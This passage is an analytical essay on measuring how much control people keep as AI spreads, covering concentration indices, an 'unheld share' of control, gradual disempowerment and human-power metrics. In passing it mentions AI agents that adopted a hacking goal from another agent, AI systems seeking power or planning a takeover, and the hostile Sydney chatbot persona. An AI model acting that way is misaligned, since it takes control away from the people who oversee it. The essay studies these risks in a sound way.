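The same choices arise in attempts to measure power over AI. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a framework but calculates no scores. It lists academia, civil society, the technology sector and government, but only as a minimum. It adopts a definition of power as "a relation among human actors", from a textbook that Dahl co-wrote. That definition excludes epidemics, markets and AI systems.

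AI models still appear in the framework, but as resources of the technology sector, along with money, data and computing power. If people act differently because of what a chatbot tells them, the index would record this as the technology sector's power over civil society. Kim and colleagues in effect assign automated processes to the groups that run them. This works well for a rule that a company wrote and can change, but badly for the AI agents that adopted a hacking goal from another agent, because it credits the technology sector with control that nobody may have had. The framework has no category for effects that none of the four groups controls.

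This could still change, because Kim and colleagues want experts to settle the final list through repeated rounds of anonymous surveys and feedback. Their proposed questions cover how to divide the groups, which data to use and how to handle missing data, but not what to do with outcomes that no group controls. They also accept that none of the groups is a single unit, and suggest that the final version might split the technology sector into ten. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which they don't use, a technology sector with 40 per cent of the power would contribute 0.16 as one holder and 0.016 as ten equal ones.

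*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index, which rates the producers of AI systems on how far the people affected can shape the systems' objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index does not need to divide a fixed total of power among holders. A producer that could no longer correct its own system would presumably score badly, since nobody else could shape the system through that producer either. An index like this can measure people's loss of influence without identifying anyone who gained it, but it cannot measure how concentrated the remaining control is.

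### Reporting the index with the unheld share

The example of the four groups suggests that reporting two numbers is better than choosing one of the four scores. The first is the index calculated from the agents' rescaled shares, which describes the balance of control among them. The second is the unheld share, which shows how much lies outside any agent's control.

| Situation | Index among agents | Unheld share |
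|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups, no epidemic | 0.25 | 0% |
| The epidemic settles 60 per cent of outcomes | 0.25 | 60% |
| During the epidemic, one group seizes what the other three have left | 1.00 | 60% |
| A dictator takes 60 per cent | 0.40 | 0% |
| One group controls an automated system that settles 60 per cent | 0.52 | 0% |
| The group can direct only half of what the system settles | 0.39 | 30% |

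No two rows are the same. The epidemic no longer looks like a dictator, and a coup during the epidemic raises the index to its maximum. Describing the epidemic as six outbreaks changes neither the index nor the unheld share, because the outbreaks together still settle 60 per cent of outcomes. If no agent controlled anything, one could not calculate the index but could still report an unheld share of 100 per cent.

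The pair of numbers also contains more information than the single scores. If H is the index among agents and u is the unheld share, counting the process as a holder gives

u² + (1 − u)² × H,

and reporting it as unheld without rescaling gives (1 − u)² × H. Anyone with H = 0.25 and u = 0.6 can therefore work out the scores of 0.40 and 0.04. But nobody can work backwards from 0.40, which could describe the epidemic, the dictator or many other situations.

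Reporting the two numbers separately also limits the effect of a poor estimate. Suppose experts agree that the four groups are equally powerful but think the epidemic might determine anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of outcomes. If the epidemic counts as a holder, the index could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.51. With two numbers, the index stays at 0.25 and only the unheld share is uncertain.

There is still a reasonable case for a single number. Kim and colleagues observe that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, became influential because they reduce something complicated to a figure that is easy to interpret and compare. A competition authority can set a threshold for one number. Countries often cannot be ranked on two numbers. If one country has an index of 0.25 with 60 per cent unheld, and another has an index of 0.40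 with 10 per cent unheld, neither is clearly worse.

A single score that counts the process as a holder is 0.40 for the first country and about 0.33 for the second. The first therefore looks more concentrated, even though its groups are equally powerful and those in the second are not. This ranking depends on how bad it is for a process to settle outcomes compared with a person. The formula squares both shares in the same way, which treats the two as equally bad, and few readers would accept that assumption if they saw it. It seems better to leave the countries unranked until someone gives a reason for preferring one to the other.

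A more serious objection is that the unheld share may be impossible to estimate. Comparing two ministers is already hard, and estimating the unheld share also requires separating the effects of all the agents from those of everything else. The shares attributed to different causes could add up to far more than one, as with the malaria epidemic in wartime Egypt. If a report published "60 per cent", readers might mistake a guess for a measurement.

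For a whole country, this objection is largely right, and a researcher may be able to say only that the unheld share is large and growing. The objection is weaker for a narrow, well-defined set of outcomes. In the earlier example of a plan to eradicate malaria, 400 of the 1,000 deaths would happen even with the plan, so the unheld share is 40 per cent. Someone who disagrees can look for another plan that would prevent some of those 400 deaths.

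Officials might also abuse the unheld share. A minister could report that software settles 60 per cent of benefit claims and that nobody controls the software. But with a single rescaled index, the minister could leave those claims out without saying so. If the report must state the unheld share, a court or a newspaper can ask which claims it includes and test whether officials can correct the software.

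People may quote the index and leave out the share of outcomes that anyone controls. A headline that gave only the 0.25 would suggest that nothing had changed since before the epidemic. One remedy is to state both numbers in a single phrase, such as "0.25 across the 40 per cent of outcomes that anyone controls", which is clumsy but makes it harder to quote the index alone.

Even the complete phrase describes only one date. It doesn't show whether people used to control the other 60 per cent, as the four groups did, or never controlled it, as with the weather. Finding out requires comparing the unheld share with an earlier figure for the same outcomes.

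## When people lose control and no one gains it

The share of control that no one holds can grow because something new, such as a disease, begins to determine outcomes, or because people gradually stop doing the things that gave them a say. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause people everywhere to lose their say in the second way, and that the loss could become permanent even if no person or machine tried to seize power.

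### How institutions could stop needing people

Economies, cultures and states often serve people badly, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems satisfy human preferences fairly well on the whole, for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely without breaking down. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important, and think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

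In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and workers' pay has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, delivery drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and most customers can afford it because they do useful work too. If AI did most of this work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and their wishes would have less effect on what companies produce. Companies would have strong reasons to make the change, because copying an AI system is much easier than training a human expert, and a company whose managers insisted on approving every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. People who expected this might also stop investing in their own skills, which would speed up the change.

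Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative kind, people direct an ever smaller part of the economy, though they may be richer than today because they own shares or receive government payments. In the absolute kind, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on. This limited how harmful a belief could become, because communities badly damaged by a belief tended to lose out to others, and the belief disappeared with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea circulating without people. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts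 became training data for later models. Other companies' models then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

Governments have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, which gave them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and for information about existing law.

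These systems might not keep each other in check. If people lost their wages, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so they would be safe only as long as it chose to keep paying. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and make larger profits. Countries that refused to automate might fall behind those that automated.

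### Who would be in control at the end

Kulveit and colleagues do not settle who would hold control after all this had happened. They write that people might effectively hand a great deal of power to AI systems, some of which might even own themselves. But they say people's loss of control need not involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", and could happen while every AI system correctly followed its instructions.

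Suppose an AI system chooses the suppliers for a supermarket chain. If the directors can overrule it and stay in business, they are in control and the system is their delegate. If overruling it would bankrupt the chain because every rival uses a similar system, the directors control what their own shops sell until the chain closes, but not what people in the country can buy. A government that could regulate the whole industry would still control what people can buy. If no government could regulate it, nobody would have that control. The AI system would be a holder of control only if it chose suppliers to pursue a goal of its own and nobody could stop it.

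Another possibility is that the owners of AI end up with the power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if AI powerful enough to dominate humanity faithfully pursued human goals, whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. That argument concerns more sudden and extreme abilities than Kulveit and colleagues need. In a slower but still rapid change, owning most of an economy at the start doesn't guarantee control of it at the end. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

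People could also lose control while still appearing to do the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If such teams were more efficient, they could drive out people who worked without AI, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. People would still hold every post, so a measure of control based on posts would show no loss.

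### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, so each loss of influence leads to another and nothing counteracts it. Jedlička considers this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose to go through or not.

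People also act on what they expect, which can change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them irrelevant might form movements, elect different governments or start serious conflicts well before AI could replace them. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations about AI.

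This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker one to the claim that the incentives point towards disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might stop them, though they think it is still possible to intervene. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would be stronger than competition, and each has prevailed at times in the past.

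The comparison with oil states can also be challenged. A commenter on Rose Hadshar's post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025) points out that Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil, and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. The commenter expects that Norway would stay democratic and share its wealth even if oil made up 95 per cent of its economy. As the commenter admits, this is a single case, and oil is a much smaller part of Norway's economy than that. Norway still needs its people to staff its army, courts and ministries, whereas the worry about AI is that a state might no longer need people for this work.

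Another commenter suggests that AI could create so much wealth that a few mildly generous owners could support everyone at almost no cost to themselves. If so, people might avoid absolute disempowerment. But they would still live on gifts they had no power to demand, so this reply doesn't address relative disempowerment.

### Power held by a few and power shifted to many

In the same post, Hadshar sorts the ways AI could concentrate power along two axes. One runs from humans to AI systems, depending on who ends up with the power. The other runs from deliberate to emergent, depending on whether someone sought that result. She places politicians who follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship near the deliberate end. Her example near the emergent end is extremely persuasive AI that arrives before any defence against it, when competing companies or states fail to agree not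 to use it. That could take only a few months, so emergent change can be quick. Hadshar expects most real cases to be mixtures, and doesn't think emergent concentration is obviously less bad than deliberate concentration.

The grid leaves out a possibility that Hadshar discusses separately. Gradual disempowerment or an AI takeover might concentrate power in a few actors, but it might instead shift it to a great many nonhuman actors. She does not say which is more likely. A concentration index would score these outcomes very differently, because power would look widely dispersed if a million AI agents held equal shares of control.

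A future that nobody steers doesn't fit the grid either. "Emergent" describes how power came to be where it is, not whether anyone has it. Competition could put one lucky company in charge of a country without anyone planning it, and that company would be a holder of control like any other. Competition could also leave no one in charge, with a hundred companies all having to do the same thing to survive.

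One reader objected that every system has a drive for power. The reader argued that a system must keep predicting its surroundings and adjusting to them to survive, and that this amounts to gaining more causal control over the future. What Hadshar calls emergent would then just be power-seeking by something slower and less familiar than a person. The reader suggested replacing her deliberate-to-emergent axis with one for timescale.

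Hadshar agreed that "emergent dynamics" was a vague phrase, but kept the distinction between such dynamics and deliberate attempts to concentrate power. She asked whether imagining an actor who is consciously trying to concentrate power gives a good model of events. It does for a ten-year plot but not for a race to deploy persuasive AI, even though the plot is much slower. She conceded that there might be a better concept.

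Her answer seems right for measuring control. If survival is enough to show that something seeks power, the description fits the plotters, the market and a virus that has circulated for centuries, so it can't distinguish them. The reader's definition of power as causal control also makes power hard to distinguish from influence. But Hadshar's word "consciously" is stricter than necessary. An AI system might plan a takeover in detail without being conscious, and it would be odd to call the result emergent for that reason. Asking whether some actor selects its actions because they lead to concentrated power would keep her distinction and avoid this problem.

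### Loss without gain

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining any. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so anything that makes people's goals unattainable reduces their control. One of their examples is a court that receives more fake evidence than it can deal with. If a court can check 100 documents a week and AI tools raise the number it receives from 80 to 1,000, the judges go from checking every document to checking a tenth of them. They have less control over whether their verdicts are correct, but the software has no control over the verdicts. Neither do most of the people who submitted fakes, because their opponents submitted them too.

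Chin and colleagues hold that talk of losing control makes sense only if one says who has lost it and at what level. A hospital that lets software arrange its rotas has lost control of who works on Tuesday, but perhaps not of how well it treats patients. The nurses may have lost control while the managers have kept it.

Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why some losses of power need a winner and others do not. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

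- Domination is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

Nobody can be dominated unless someone dominates them, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. Bales uses this difference to criticise a quick argument for worrying about AI, which assumes that people must lose power if AI systems gain it. The argument depends on confusing power-to with power-over. AI systems would probably seek power-to, because it helps with almost any goal.

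Under the same distinction, people in a future nobody steers could be incapacitated and disenfranchised but not dominated. Bales mostly considers AI systems that seek power, but he notes that many systems with modest goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to. He compares them to locusts, which can strip a region of its plants even though each insect eats very little.

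People could also suffer one of these losses without the other. In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy while humanity keeps the Earth and flourishes there, but has no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, partly because the answer depends on how bad the outcome would be.

### Measuring what people can achieve

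Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring gradual disempowerment through measures such as AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of laws. Researchers could collect most of this data fairly soon, but it measures how much AI does rather than how much control people have kept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules. Two companies might each leave 90 per cent of their decisions to AI, even though only one of them could take those decisions back.

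*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes scoring human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. A low score describes only people's present influence, and its loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to recover it. The score does not show how influence is divided among people, and assigning it requires a judgment about which kinds of influence matter. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even when only military systems are considered.

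Heitzig and Potham (2025) give a more precise measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They designed it as an objective for AI agents, which would increase people's power without guessing what people want. In a small simulation, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

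The measure starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, V is the probability that the person would achieve it if they wanted to, given their own mistakes and other people's behaviour. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂(sum of V^ζ over all the goals).

Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

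If nobody steers the future, the person can no longer affect which of the eight outcomes occurs. If one outcome is certain, the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. If all eight are equally likely, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 and the person has −3 bits. The measure therefore records a loss of three or six bits without requiring anyone to gain them.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that gives most weight to those with the least power. They developed this rule further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), where they derive it from a list of conditions. One condition is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. Another is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged. The result is

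P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all the people),

where I is each person's power and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, reducing one person from one bit to none outweighs any gain to another person who started with one bit. The table applies the formula to four people.

| Situation | Each person's power in bits | Combined power |
|---|---|---|
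| Everyone can choose among eight outcomes | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| One person has most of the same total | 9, 1, 1, 1 | −0.59 |
| One person has all of it | 12, 0, 0, 0 | −1.59 |
| Nobody can influence anything | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.00 |

The formula clearly separates the equal group from the other three, but it gives nearly the same result for a dictatorship as for a future that nobody steers. In a population of a million, the difference would be about a millionth of a bit. This makes sense for an AI agent that should avoid both, but it makes the combined figure a poor guide to whether anyone has gained the power that others lost. The figure also falls by one bit whenever the population doubles, even if every person is as powerful as before, so comparing two dates requires correcting for population.

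The 2026 version can also give a high score to someone with no influence, because it counts goals achieved regardless of who brings them about. Goals that take longer count for less. Suppose a town's public building is a library this year and will be a gym next year and a theatre the year after, whatever the residents do. If each year's delay takes off a tenth, a resident's scores for the three goals are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which gives log₂(1² + 0.9² + 0.81²) = 1.30 bits. A resident who could choose whether the building permanently became a gym or a theatre next year would score only slightly higher, at 1.39 bits. Subtracting what each would score by acting at random, as one can with POWER, leaves 0 bits for the first resident and 0.90 for the second. Without this correction, people could seem powerful in an automated economy that happened to provide many things they might want.

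Individual scores barely change when people lose their vote, which is a harder problem. Suppose a million and one people choose between two parties, and each is equally likely to want either. One voter's favourite wins with probability 0.5004, so under the 2025 formula the voter has −0.998 bits of power over the result. If a coin toss replaced the election, the voter would lose only 0.002 bits, falling to −1. The voters as a group would fall from one bit to −1. In Bales's terms, the individual measure detects incapacitation well but could miss disenfranchisement almost entirely. Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention that one could also measure the power of groups, and this seems essential for measuring control over a country's political future.

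### A concentration index or a separate measure

If processes count as holders of control, a future that nobody steers shows up in a concentration index. The table compares this method with listing only agents as holders and also reporting the unheld share and the share of control that people have. Its example is an invented country of 1,000 people who start with equal control.

| Situation | Index with processes as holders | Index among agents | Unheld share | People's share |
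|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0% | 100% |
| One person takes 90 per cent | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0% | 100% |
| Competition settles 90 per cent | 0.81 | 0.001 | 90% | 10% |
| A million AI agents share 90 per cent equally | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0% | 10% |

Counting competition as a holder raises the index from 0.001 to 0.81, a change that is easy to see. If only agents count, the index stays at 0.001, and only the other two figures show that people have lost nine tenths of their control.

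Another argument for counting competition, which does not apply to epidemics, is that competition can build on itself as a dictator's power does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each step of automation adds to the pressure for the next, and that companies or countries that hold back lose out to those that don't. If concentrated power is dangerous because it entrenches itself and defeats opposition, competition could be as dangerous as a dictator.

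But the two need different remedies, which an index of 0.81 for both doesn't reveal. The index also depends on whether the process is counted as one system or several, as with the epidemic and its provincial outbreaks. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three systems, the economy, culture and the state, and say they could have added others, such as law and research. If each of the three determined 30 per cent of outcomes, the index would be 0.27 instead of 0.81. Yet Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the three systems reinforce each other, which is a reason to treat them as one.

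Counting processes as holders of control doesn't help to detect the shift of power that Hadshar describes. When a million AI agents take 90 per cent of the control, the index falls to about a hundredth of its starting value, whether or not processes are counted. Only the people's share of control shows the loss. That share is not enough by itself, because it stays at 100 per cent when one person takes over.

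Overall, a separate measure of human power is the better choice. It records what people have lost whether the control went to AI agents or to no one, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many processes there are. Its main weakness is that few institutions have a duty to act when people in general lose control, whereas competition authorities and constitutional courts already deal with concentrated power. A law could address this by setting a separate threshold for people's share of power. For example, it could require a public inquiry if officials lost the ability to correct more than half of a ministry's automated decisions.
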